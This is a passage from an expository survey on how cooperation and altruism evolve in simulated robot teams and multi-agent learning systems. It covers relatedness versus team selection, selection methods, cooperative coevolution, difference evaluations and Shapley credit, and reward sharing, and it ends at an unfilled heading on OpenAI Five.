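Muir's hens and the Colorado marmots lived among relatives, so neither study could separate the effects of relatedness from those of selection between groups. A simulation can separate them, because the designer can change which agents share a genome without changing whose score determines selection. Waibel and colleagues did this with foraging robots. Their teams were either genetically homogeneous or heterogeneous, and the program selected parents either by their own scores (individual selection) or by their team's (team selection). They tested each of the four combinations on three tasks.

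### Ten robots and two kinds of token

The simulated robots were modelled on a real robot two centimetres wide and four centimetres tall. They searched a square arena for tokens and pushed them to a zone along its one white wall. One robot could push a small token, but pushing a large token took at least two. Each genome set the connections of a small neural network that turned a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds.

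| Task | Tokens in the arena | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers the token |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | 1 to every member of the team |
| Altruistic foraging | 6 small, 4 large | As above for each kind of token |

Waibel and colleagues call the third task altruistic because robots that push large tokens always end up with fewer points than teammates that don't. Based on the points alone, this would be only weak altruism, since a pusher also gets a point for each large token it delivers. But a robot at a large token has to wait for a partner when it could be collecting small tokens, so pushing can also lower its own score.

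For each task and combination, Waibel and colleagues evolved 100 teams of ten robots for 300 generations, and repeated this 20 times. A robot's score was its average over ten three-minute trials with random starting positions. They then tested the best team from every run in another thousand trials.

| | Homogeneous, individual selection | Homogeneous, team selection | Heterogeneous, individual selection | Heterogeneous, team selection |
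|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | Middle | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Cooperative foraging | Joint best | Joint best | Joint worst | Joint worst |
| Altruistic foraging | Joint best, favoured large tokens | Joint best, favoured large tokens | Joint worst, favoured small tokens | Joint worst, favoured large tokens |

In individual foraging, heterogeneous teams under individual selection came close to the maximum score. They had a clear advantage because a population of 1,000 different robots tests 1,000 genomes per generation, while 100 teams of clones test only 100. Waibel and colleagues removed this advantage by cutting the heterogeneous population to 100 robots and giving each homogeneous team one trial instead of ten. Every genome was then tested equally, and these heterogeneous teams did no better than the homogeneous ones. Heterogeneous teams under team selection were still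 the worst, because a good forager in a poor team had little chance of becoming a parent.

In cooperative foraging, the best homogeneous teams scored up to 70% higher than the heterogeneous ones. All members of a team received the same points, so individual and team selection were equivalent even in heterogeneous teams. Equalising the number of genomes did not close the gap. Waibel and colleagues then gave five points to each of the two robots that pushed a large token, instead of one point to each of the ten team members. With this change, heterogeneous teams did better under individual selection than under team selection, but they still scored lower than homogeneous teams, probably because coordination was harder for them. A robot in a heterogeneous team has to work with nine different partners, which change every generation, whereas a clone works only with copies of itself.

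In altruistic foraging, heterogeneous teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under team selection they collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, because a robot no longer gained by out-scoring its teammates, but their total score was not significantly better. The two controls gave the same ranking as in cooperative foraging. However, rewarding only the robots that push a large token removes the altruism from the task, because a robot then earns five times as much for a large token as for a small one. The remaining gap between homogeneous and heterogeneous teams is therefore better evidence about coordination than about free-riding.

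Waibel and colleagues showed free-riding more directly in a further experiment. They evolved heterogeneous teams under individual selection for 300 generations, giving five points to each robot that pushed a large token, and the robots came to favour large tokens. They then gave one point to every team member instead. The total reward per large token was still ten points, but by generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens and the teams' scores had fallen. The robots still pushed some large tokens because their simple networks could not reliably distinguish them from small ones.

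Either relatedness or team selection was enough to make the robots favour large tokens. A 2024 review, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes these results as an effect of relatedness, with unrelated robots evolving to push small tokens and related ones large tokens. This is true only under individual selection, because unrelated robots also favoured large tokens when the program selected by team score.

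In *Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants*, Waibel (2007) used the results to write guidelines for designers, recommending homogeneous teams under team selection for five of six kinds of task. The exception is a task that needs no cooperation and in which the designer knows what each agent contributed. For this kind, Waibel recommends heterogeneous teams under individual selection. None of the three tasks studied rewarded specialisation, so the guidelines may not apply where a team needs members with different skills.

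### Why the level made no difference among clones

Homogeneous teams performed equally well under individual and team selection in all three tasks. This is what proportional copying, known as roulette-wheel selection, should produce. Suppose the ten clones in a team score *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, and the scores of the whole population add up to *S*. Under individual selection, robot *i* has a chance of *sᵢ*/*S*, so the genome they all share has a chance of

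(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀)/*S*

Under team selection, the team's chance is its total score divided by *S*, which is the same number, however the points are distributed among the clones.

Other selection methods can break this equality. Suppose a team of three clones of one genome scores 9, 2 and 1, and a team of three clones of another scores 5 each. With roulette-wheel selection, the first genome has a 12/27 chance of being chosen under either individual or team selection. If the program copies only the top-scoring individual or team, the first genome wins under individual selection (9 against 5), and the second wins under team selection (15 against 12).

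Waibel and colleagues tested this by letting only the top 30% reproduce, and again found no difference between individual and team selection in any task. This may be because their clones started each trial in random positions and the program averaged scores over ten trials, so the effects of luck tended to average out. A task in which one clone regularly does well by making the others do worse would be a harder test.

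### Altruistic foragers and signallers

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, compared the same four combinations in two other settings. One was a simple model of 20 foraging ants. A small food item gave 1 point to the ant that found it. A large item needed two carriers and gave 0.8 points to every ant in the team. An ant that carried a large item instead of a small one therefore gave up 0.2 points and earned its teammates a combined 15.2. Ants that ignored small items and worked only on large ones counted as altruists. Altruists stayed below 10% in heterogeneous teams under individual selection but spread in the other three combinations.

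Teams of clones had more altruists under team selection than under individual selection, although their performance did not differ significantly. With strictly proportional copying, the difference in altruists could arise only by chance.

In the other setting, teams of ten robots looked for food and avoided poison. The food and the poison both gave off red light, so the robots could not tell them apart from a distance. The robots could emit blue light, and one that signalled near food helped its teammates find it. But only eight robots fitted around the food, so the signaller risked losing its place. Floreano and colleagues tested every combination of team composition and selection level, with and without working blue lights. The ability to signal raised performance by between 7.1% and 16.7% in three combinations, and lowered it by 4.7% in heterogeneous teams under individual selection.

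Homogeneous teams under team selection sometimes evolved an inferior signalling system, even though their members had the same interests. In 12 of 20 runs, the robots lit up near food and moved towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison and moved away from blue light, which worked less well. No population switched from one system to the other, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have made communication useless.

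In both settings, heterogeneous teams under team selection evolved altruists but performed no better than the selfish heterogeneous teams. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to mating robots from different teams and regrouping the offspring at random, which broke up any combination that worked well. They did this deliberately, since inbreeding within successful teams would soon have made them homogeneous. The poor results are therefore evidence only against team selection that randomly regroups heterogeneous teams. Neither robot study tried copying such teams whole.

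### Between clones and strangers

Most animals are neither clones of their companions nor unrelated to them. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, studied these intermediate cases with 200 groups of eight simulated robots under individual selection. A robot that delivered a food item could keep the reward *c*, or give it up so that the other seven robots shared a benefit *b*. Waibel and colleagues set relatedness, *r*, by mixing clones of different genomes. For example, in a group with seven copies of one genome and one of another, 42 of the 56 ordered pairs of robots share a genome, so *r* is 0.75.

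The experiment combined five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of *c* to *b*, with 20 runs of each combination. After 500 generations, robots shared most items where *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and very few where it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Where the two were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour, and the level of sharing drifted and varied much more between runs. When *c*/*b* was 0.01, sharing an item gave the other robots a hundred times what the finder gave up. Unrelated robots still hardly shared, while robots with a relatedness of 0.25 shared nearly everything.

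Hamilton's rule worked even though the robots violated some of the assumptions biologists often use to derive it, such as weak selection. More than 40% of the single mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. But costs and benefits were additive by design, because the value of a shared item did not depend on what other robots did. The experiment therefore did not test the rule in games like the one with groups of three, where relatedness alone could not predict the outcome.

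*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) found a similar contrast in pairs of robots. In all ten runs with random partners, the robots evolved to help very little. By the end, they helped less often than they did by accident when they could not see their partner, which suggests that they were avoiding it. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help often.

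### How scores become copies

In the 2011 experiment, a robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its score. Many programs use other selection methods. In *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013) compare five methods and show that the choice can change which behaviour evolves. Their 1,000 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. A cooperator gave its partner a benefit *B* at a cost *C* to itself, with *B* always larger than *C*. With probability *r*, an agent met a partner of its own type, and otherwise a random one.

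- Proportionate selection gives each agent a chance proportional to its score.
- Rank selection gives each agent a chance proportional to its position when the agents are sorted from worst to best.
- Truncation-proportionate selection does the same as proportionate selection, but only among a top fraction *t* of the population.
- Truncation-uniform selection gives every agent in the top fraction the same chance.
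- Tournament selection draws *s* agents at random and copies the one with the highest score.

The case of a few cooperators in a population of defectors shows why the method matters. With a baseline of *C* added to keep scores from going negative, almost every defector scores *C*. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r* and scores *B*, which is more than *C*. Otherwise it meets a defector and scores 0.

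With proportionate selection, a cooperator that scores *B* leaves *B*/*C* times as many offspring as an ordinary defector, and one that scores 0 leaves none. Cooperators therefore spread if *rB*/*C* exceeds 1, which is Hamilton's rule. In tournaments of size *s*, a cooperator that scores *B* wins every tournament it enters and leaves *s* offspring on average. Cooperators therefore spread if *rs* exceeds 1, and increasing *B* doesn't help them.

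| Selection method | Rare cooperators spread if | Threshold with *B* = 2, *C* = 1 | Threshold with *B* = 4, *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | *r* > *C*/*B* | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rank | *r* > 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truncation-proportionate, top 20% | *r* > 0.2*C*/*B* | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Truncation-uniform, top 20% | *r* > 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tournaments of five | *r* > 1/5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Lichocki and colleagues checked these conditions in simulations with 2,040 combinations of benefit and relatedness. Relatedness favoured cooperation under all five methods, but the size of the benefit mattered only under the two proportionate methods. The thresholds also help explain why homogeneous teams are a safe choice, since clones have an *r* of 1, which is above every threshold in the table.

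Stronger selection makes it easier for cooperation to start but can make it harder for it to take over. In tournaments of five, rare cooperators spread if *r* is above 0.2, but rare defectors also spread if *r* is below 0.8, so both types persist between these values. Under weaker selection, where the top 80% reproduce with equal chances, rare cooperators spread only if *r* is above 0.8 and rare defectors only if it is below 0.2, so whichever type is already common stays common between these values.

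The finding that the benefit's size can be irrelevant depends partly on the game. Two players can get only four scores (0, *C*, *B* and *B* + *C*), and their order is the same for every *B* larger than *C*. In a public-goods game with larger groups, a bigger multiplier can change the ranking by lifting cooperators in good groups above free-riders in poor ones. When agents are selected by rank, as in population-based training, doubling the benefit of cooperation has no effect on whether it evolves unless the order of the scores changes.

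### Sums, best members and variety

Waibel and colleagues scored a team by adding up its members' points. In *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, Houghton (2025) compared this with scoring a group by its best member. The two methods can rank the same groups differently. If the members of one group score 150, 10, 0 and 0, and each of the four members of another scores 50, the second group has the higher total (200 against 160), but the first has the better top scorer (150 against 50).

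Houghton's agents were rules for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at the same time according to their neighbours' states. Each rule started with one active cell, and its score was the number of updates before the row was empty. Rules that seemed to run forever scored −1. High scores are hard to find because a small change to a long-running rule can make it run forever. The population had 25 groups of four rules. In each generation, the program replaced the lowest-scoring group with recombined and mutated offspring of the highest-scoring one.

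After 5,000 generations, the fittest rule in the population had a median score of 149 across 100 runs when the program scored groups by their best member, and 48.5 when it scored them by the sum of their members' scores. Without groups, the median was 40. In a sample of ten million random rules, scores above 149 were about 13 times rarer than scores above 48.5. Best-member scoring had not reached its limit by 5,000 generations, and the median rose to 276.5 in 18 longer runs.

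Houghton attributes the result to diversity. A weak rule survives if it shares a group with a strong one, and parts of it may later be useful when combined with other rules. In a typical run with sum scoring, 97 of the 100 rules ended up with the same score, compared with 29 in a typical run with best-member scoring.

Houghton calls best-member scoring "cooperation", but no rule in the model helps another or gives anything up. The scoring protects weak members, and it would protect free-riders too. The comparison also measures success by the best rule in the population, which is close to what best-member scoring selects for. Best-member scoring therefore suits a designer who needs one excellent solution, but it puts no pressure on the other three members to contribute.

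A designer can instead reward a group for having members that do different things. Goldsby and colleagues did this in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each program could speed up its own copying by performing one of five logic tasks. The most rewarding task quadrupled a program's speed and the least rewarding ones only doubled it, so selection within groups favoured the most rewarding task. At regular intervals, they drew five of the 400 groups at random, copied the one whose members performed the greatest variety of tasks, and repeated this 400 times. Unlike the researchers in the robot studies, they copied successful groups whole, so combinations of different members could persist.

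Groups performed an average of 0.77 of the five tasks when selection acted only within groups, 4.46 when it acted only between groups, and 4.51 when it acted at both levels. Selection between groups fully overcame selection within them, but the conflict was mild because every task the group needed also rewarded the program that performed it. When Goldsby and colleagues made every task slow down the program that performed it, the average under both kinds of selection fell to 3.66.

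Migration reduced the average more, from 4.51 to 2.99 when 5% of offspring moved to another group and to 2.05 when 20% did. Lengthening the interval between group tournaments tenfold had a much smaller effect, reducing the average from 4.71 to 3.85, even though it gave selection within groups more time to act. This is some evidence against Williams's argument that groups turn over too slowly for group selection to work, at least where the conflict is mild and no members migrate. In groups with several lineages, the lineages that did the most highly rewarded tasks also evolved to limit their own reproduction, much as Wynne-Edwards had proposed for animals.

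Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, evolved simulated agents that took on different roles without being scored for variety. The agents could graze, which worked only if they moved more slowly than average, or overlap with a richer agent and receive some of its resources. An agent reproduced if its resources stayed above one threshold for long enough, and died if they stayed below another.

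Selection between groups acted on what all members of a group had in common, which was most of their neural controller and a second network that generated mutations. A group's score was everything its members grazed minus what they used to move and stay alive, plus a small bonus for long-lived members. Exchanges between agents did not count because one agent's gain was another's loss.

Over 2,000 generations, agents came to receive more through exchange. In long test runs, some lived mainly by grazing and others mainly by exchange. Individual agents switched between these roles during their lives, but the proportion of the group in each role stayed roughly stable. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that exchange helped the group survive as new members replaced those that died.

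They also tested which inherited part mattered more. Replacing the evolved mutation network with random noise only slightly slowed the groups' accumulation of resources, but when the controller was also random, the groups gained almost nothing. This shows that the evolved controller was essential, but not that selection between groups was necessary to produce it. Showing that would require evolving the same controller under individual selection alone and checking whether the roles still appeared.

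## Assigning credit to team members in cooperative coevolution

Waibel recommended teams of clones for most tasks, but some teams need members with different skills. A football team needs a goalkeeper and attackers, and good attackers make poor goalkeepers. Cooperative coevolution evolves such teams by keeping a separate population for each role. The members of a team still share one result, so the program has to turn that result into a score for each of them.

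### One population per role

Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong developed cooperative coevolution in the 1990s. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) describes the original algorithm, which repeats steps 2 to 5.

1. Set-up: the program creates one population for each role, such as goalkeepers, defenders, midfielders and attackers.
2. Turn-taking: it chooses one population to update. The populations take turns.
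3. Team formation: it puts each member of that population in a team with the current best member of every other population.
4. Scoring: the team performs the task, and the member under test receives the team's score. Its partners' scores don't change.
5. Breeding: the program copies and alters the members with high scores, then moves on to the next population.

Goalkeepers compete only with other goalkeepers for places in the next generation, so a goalkeeper can't gain by free-riding on its defenders. A goalkeeper that helps the team will score higher. All the goalkeepers under test also have the same partners, which removes the noise that random team-mates add to a shared score. But the program tests each goalkeeper with only one set of partners, and a different set might suit it better.

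In this version the designer sets the number of roles. Potter and De Jong's *Cooperative Coevolution* (2000) describes a later version in which the roles emerge during evolution, driven by pressure to raise the fitness of the whole system.

### Choosing partners and combining scores

The program can also test each member with random partners instead of the current best ones, or with several sets of partners. Luke and colleagues compared these options on eight mathematical problems, each with 100 variables that the program divided among 2 to 100 populations. Each run allowed up to one million tests.

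Choosing the current best partners worked best on the two easiest problems, maximising the sum of the variables and maximising their median. On most of the others, shuffling worked best. The program puts every population in random order, forms one team from the first member of each, another from the second member of each, and so on, and gives each team's score to all its members.

Shuffling uses tests efficiently because each test scores every member of a team at once. With 100 populations and 1,000 tests per generation, testing members one at a time allows only ten members per population, whereas shuffling allows 1,000. These larger populations probably explain much of shuffling's success. When Luke and colleagues kept the shuffled populations small and used the spare tests to score each member repeatedly, shuffling was rarely among the best methods.

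If a member has several scores, the program has to combine them. Averaging them reduces the effect of luck. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) places each member in several random teams for this reason, since a bad agent is unlikely to land in a good team repeatedly. Using the highest score instead helps keep a good member from looking bad because its partners were poor. Luke and colleagues used the highest score and found that a second test per member often helped when there were many populations, though seldom by much.

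Recent systems still differ on both choices. *Cooperative Coevolution versus Monolithic Evolutionary Search for Semi-Supervised Tabular Classification* (2026) tests each member with the current best partner and several random ones, and keeps the highest score. *Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025) averages the scores and compares four rules for choosing partners. Only one rule produced steady progress and passed the performance threshold, so a poor choice of partners can make the method fail.

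Language-model systems that form teams face a similar choice. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) assigns three agents to each task, favouring agents with good records but also those that have seen few tasks of that type. If it always chose the three with the best records, the others would get no experience and never improve.

### When averaging favours a safe action

Suppose a scout robot finds tokens and a carrier robot brings them home. Each can go to a rich site far away or a poorer site nearby, or stay at base. The table gives the team's score.

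| | Carrier goes far | Carrier goes near | Carrier stays at base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout goes far | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Scout goes near | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Scout stays at base | 0 | 7 | 6 |

In the best team, both robots travel far. Suppose each population starts evenly split among the three habits, and the program tests every scout with all three kinds of carrier.

| | Average score | Best score | Worst score |
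|---|---|---|---|
| Scout goes far | 3.67 | 10 | 0 |
| Scout goes near | 5.33 | 8 | 1 |
| Scout stays at base | 4.33 | 7 | 0 |

Scouts that go near have a higher average score and a higher worst score than scouts that go far, and the same is true for carriers. If the program copies robots in proportion to their average score, the share that go far drops from 33% to 28% in one generation and to 18% in the next. As fewer scouts go far, carriers that go far become less useful, and vice versa. Testing each robot with the current best partner doesn't help once that partner goes near, because a scout that goes far then scores 1 instead of 8.

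Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as preferring a worse stable combination of actions to the best one because each action in the worse combination does better with arbitrary partners. Neither robot is free-riding, since both always receive the same score.

Paul Wiegand, Liviu Panait and Sean Luke studied this problem in cooperative coevolution in the early 2000s. One remedy from this work is leniency, which scores each member by its best result across several partners. In the example, with three random carriers, a scout that goes far has an expected best score of 7.3, compared with 7.5 for one that goes near. With four carriers, the scout that goes far scores higher, at 8.2 compared with 7.7. The program therefore needs at least four tests per robot at the start, and more if far-going partners become rare.

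Another remedy biases the search by mixing a member's ordinary score with an estimate of how it would score with ideal partners. In the example, the ideal-partner score needs a weight of more than 45% for going far to score higher overall. If the best team scored 12 instead of 10, a weight of 20% would be enough, but if it scored 9, the weight would have to exceed 67%. Panait, Wiegand and Luke, in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization* (2004), likewise found that a fixed bias is quite sensitive to the properties of the problem. The designer also has to know or guess the ideal partners.

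Agents that learn from reward have the same difficulty. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found it in both main families of learning algorithm, those that estimate the value of actions and those that adjust a policy directly. To overcome it, they train agents first on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer what the agents have learned to the original task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use an optimistic method closer to leniency. An agent considers several possible next states and learns from the one with the highest estimated value.

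### Scoring a member by what the team would lose

Leniency deals with unsuitable partners, but a shared score also hides which members contributed. The difference evaluation, which David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino developed, addresses this second problem. It is

*Dᵢ* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋*ᵢ* + *cᵢ*)

Here *G* is the team's score, *z* is the state of the whole system, and *z*₋*ᵢ* is the part of that state that member *i* doesn't affect. The constant *cᵢ* stands in for the member, and often represents the member's absence. The difference evaluation is the team's score minus what the score would be without the member, or with a default in its place.

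In the five-player public-goods game, each cooperator adds 2 to the team's total. If the default is a free-rider, a cooperator's difference evaluation is 2 and a free-rider's is 0, whatever the other four players do. The score rewards cooperation, as team fitness does, but without noise from partners, so in this game a team of 101 would be as easy to score as a team of five.

Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (2004), explain these advantages through two properties. A member's score is aligned with the team's if any action by the member that raises one also raises the other. It is learnable if it depends much more on the member's own actions than on other members' actions. The difference evaluation is always aligned, because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on what the member does. How learnable it is depends on the task, since the subtraction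 can remove anywhere from none to all of the noise from other members.

In Agogino and Tumer's test problem, robots observe targets. An observation is worth the target's value divided by the square of the robot's distance from it, and only the closest robot's observation of each target counts for the team. Suppose target X has a value of 36, target Y has a value of 24, and robots see only the targets listed.

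| | Observes | Own score | Team's score | Team's score without it | Difference evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | X from a distance of 2 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | X from a distance of 3 | 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Robot 3 | Y from a distance of 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Robot 2 is redundant, so its difference evaluation is 0. If it moved to within 2 units of an unobserved target with a value of 4, its own score would fall from 4 to 1, but the team's score would rise from 15 to 16 and its difference evaluation from 0 to 1. Selection on own scores would favor staying, while selection on the difference evaluation would favor moving to the new target.

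But a zero doesn't always mean that a robot is dispensable. If robot 2 were also 2 units from X, both it and robot 1 would get zero, because the team would lose nothing if only one of them left. If both left, the team would lose 9.

The designer also needs to know what the team would have scored without each member. This is easy to calculate for these robots, since the program only has to find the second-closest robot to each target. The calculation keeps the other robots' paths the same, although they can sense one another and might have moved differently if one had been missing. If no formula gives the score, the program may have to run the task again for each member. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper on using language models to design rewards, objects that difference evaluations scale poorly and require privileged information. This objection is serious if the team's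 task is slow or happens only once, but weak in a simulator where the designer can calculate the missing score directly.

### Own, team and difference scores compared

Agogino and Tumer evolved ten simulated robots, each with its own population of ten neural networks, and selected the networks by the robot's own score, the team's score or a difference evaluation. Robots selected on their own scores improved quickly but soon stopped. Those selected on the team's score improved slowly and eventually overtook them. The difference evaluation gave the best results by a wide margin. In a harder test with 30 robots and 30 targets in new places each time, selection on own scores did especially badly, because neighbouring robots all headed for the same valuable target.

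The reported gains are large, but they are measured relative to robots with random controllers. The difference evaluation did 300% better than own scores and more than 200% better than team scores in the simpler tests, and up to 600% better than team scores in the harder one. All the results plotted for the harder test lie between about 1,100 and 1,450, so the best robots collected at most about a third more information than the worst. The ranking of the three methods is more informative than the percentages. In a follow-up, *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (2008), Agogino and Tumer report that the advantage over team scores grew with more robots and with noisier sensors.

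*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) shows another way that scoring agents individually can fail. It trains two agents in a cooking game where only one of them can supply ingredients. The agents learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for each intermediate step, but the return fell to 0.4 when the same credit went only to the agent that performed the step. In one set of runs, the supplier's usable deliveries dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. These agents learned from reward instead of evolving, but an evolutionary program that scored only the agent that acted would give the supplier just as little reason to help.

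Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used the difference evaluation in cooperative coevolution, with 10 to 100 agents and a separate population for each. They tested it on the target-observing task and on another in which agents had to spread out as far as possible. In the second task, removing an agent always raised the team's average spacing, so instead of removing the agent they replaced it with a default that had a fixed spacing.

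Scoring members by the difference evaluation instead of the team's score improved performance by up to 50%. Adding leniency made almost no difference with ten agents but helped with 100. The best method instead added a "hall of fame", which stores the best teams so far. Half of a member's score was its difference evaluation in its current team, and the other half was how much the best stored team gained or lost when the member took its counterpart's place. This method performed 48.7% better on average than using the team's score, and up to 75% better. It also required extra tests, and Colby and Tumer compared the methods by generation, which favors methods that need more tests.

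The hall of fame helps because the difference evaluation alone doesn't cure relative overgeneralisation. For a given partner, the evaluation subtracts the same amount whatever the member does, so it can't change which action scores best. Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, prove that when the best action scores below the population's average, the difference evaluation leaves it with a larger share of the next generation than the team's score does. With the scouts and carriers, their formula gives going far a share of 30.7%, compared with 27.5% under the team's score. Both are below the starting share of 33.3%, so the difference evaluation only slows the decline. It does so by adding the same constant to every score, which weakens proportional selection but would have no effect in a program that copies by rank.

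### Tasks that need several members at once

Suppose a target is worth 12 to the team, but only if at least three robots are there together. If two robots wait at the target, the team scores nothing with or without either of them, so both get a difference evaluation of zero. This evaluation does not indicate that they are one robot short. If a fourth robot joins three others, all four get zero, because the team would still score 12 if any one of them left.

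The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this second problem. It is the average of what a member adds when members join the team one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Robots at the target | Team's score | Difference evaluation of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Shapley values always add up to the team's score, but calculating them exactly requires a score for every possible subset of the team. A team of ten has 1,024 subsets, and a team of 30 has more than a billion. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses credit based on Shapley values to train a planner and several workers that share one language-model policy. It combines this credit with rewards for accurate final answers and correct tool use.

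Other recent methods also compare what happened with what might have happened, but apply the comparison to groups of agents or to agents that act in turn. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the team's reward as a sum of rewards that different subsets of agents earn together, so a group of three can receive credit as a group. *COSAC* (2026) estimates credit in teams whose members act one after another. In one test, five agents placed weights on a beam and the reward depended on how level it was, so the value of each placement depended on all the others. *COSAC*'s estimates had the lowest error of the methods compared.

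None of these ways of dividing a reward helps when a task needs three robots and three have never reached it together, because the team hasn't yet earned any reward to divide. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) therefore adds a reward for coordinated exploration, which agents can earn before they solve the task.

### Selecting both members and teams

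A program can also use individual scores and team scores at different stages. *Orthogonal evolution of teams* (Soule and Komireddy, 2007) introduced a class of algorithms that treat the same agents both as a population of teams and as separate populations for each role. In one version, the program picks a parent for each role by its individual score, then combines the parents' offspring into a new team, which replaces one with a low team score. This favors agents that perform well individually and removes teams whose members work badly together.

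The aim is to produce members that make errors on different cases. Suppose three programs vote on the answers to yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and if no two of them are ever wrong on the same question, it is always right. Members have the same individual score in all three teams, so only the team score can distinguish the teams. But this approach also needs a meaningful individual score for each member, which is easier to obtain for a voter than for a robot that contributes only by helping others.

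*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) uses the team's reward for evolution and each robot's own reward for learning. Its method, MERL, keeps a population of ten teams, each a single neural network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each robot. Evolution selects and alters whole teams, while a separate team learns by gradient descent from the experience of all the teams. The program regularly copies this learner over the weakest team in the population, and the copy's descendants survive only if they earn a good team reward.

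The main test used the target-observing robots again, but a target counted only if enough robots were there at the same time. The number required ranged from one to seven. Each robot's own reward was how close it was to its nearest target, which is easy to learn from but ignores the rest of the team. MERL did best whatever the number required, while the other methods' performance fell quickly once a target needed more than three robots. Learners that received a weighted sum of the two rewards could reach targets but failed to form the groups needed to observe them.

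Evolution also protected the teams when each robot's own reward was misleading. In a game where the robots had to reach a target while an opponent pushed them away, selection discarded almost every copy of the learner, and evolution without learning did slightly better than MERL. MERL therefore helps most when each robot's own reward teaches skills that are useful to the team. Khadka and colleagues ran each experiment only five times. They also didn't compare MERL with the difference evaluation, so their results don't show whether MERL is better than giving each robot credit for its own contribution.

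## Mixing individual and team reward in team-game agents

MERL kept two kinds of reward apart, using each robot's own reward for learning and the team's reward for evolution. Many designers of team-game agents instead add the two together, so that an agent learns from

(1 − *t*) × its own reward + *t* × its team's average reward

Each agent learns only from its own reward when *t* is 0, and all members of a team learn from the same reward when *t* is 1. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes this kind of mixture as the simplest way to balance selfish and social rewards.

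### How much sharing removes free-riding

In a public-goods game with *n* players and a multiplier of *r*, an agent that contributes 1 changes its own payoff by *r*/*n* − 1 and the team's average by (*r* − 1)/*n*. Contributing therefore raises the mixed reward if

(1 − *t*)(*r*/*n* − 1) + *t*(*r* − 1)/*n* > 0

Multiplying by *n* and solving for *t* gives

*t* > (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

With five players and a multiplier of 3, the threshold is 0.5. With the same multiplier, it rises to 0.875 for a team of 17 and 0.98 for a team of 101. In a large team, agents gain by free-riding unless the members share almost all of their reward.

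Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold. When *t* is 0.5 in a team of five, an agent's reward weights its own payoff by 0.6 (0.5 directly and 0.1 through the team's average) and each team-mate's payoff by 0.1. A team-mate's payoff therefore counts one sixth as much as the agent's own, which is also the assortment that cooperation needs to evolve in this game.

Sharing also makes some skills harder to learn. Suppose an agent is learning to aim, which raises only its own reward, and luck makes each team member's reward vary independently and by the same amount. A larger *t* reduces the effect of good aim on the mixed reward and adds more of the team-mates' luck. If each team-mate's reward has *w* times the weight of the agent's own, detecting an improvement takes 1 + (*n* − 1)*w*² times as many episodes as it would without sharing. The table gives the results for a team of five.

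| *t* | Weight of own reward | Weight of each team-mate's reward | Effect of contributing in the public-goods game | Episodes needed to detect better aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 1.02 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.11 times as many |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | +0.24 | 1.79 times as many |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 5 times as many |

Sharing reward can make each agent's feedback noisier, and most of the harm comes when sharing is nearly complete. In the public-goods game itself, sharing adds no noise, because each player's own payoff already depends on what the others contribute. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off across the field, between preventing free-riding and giving each agent clear feedback.

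### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

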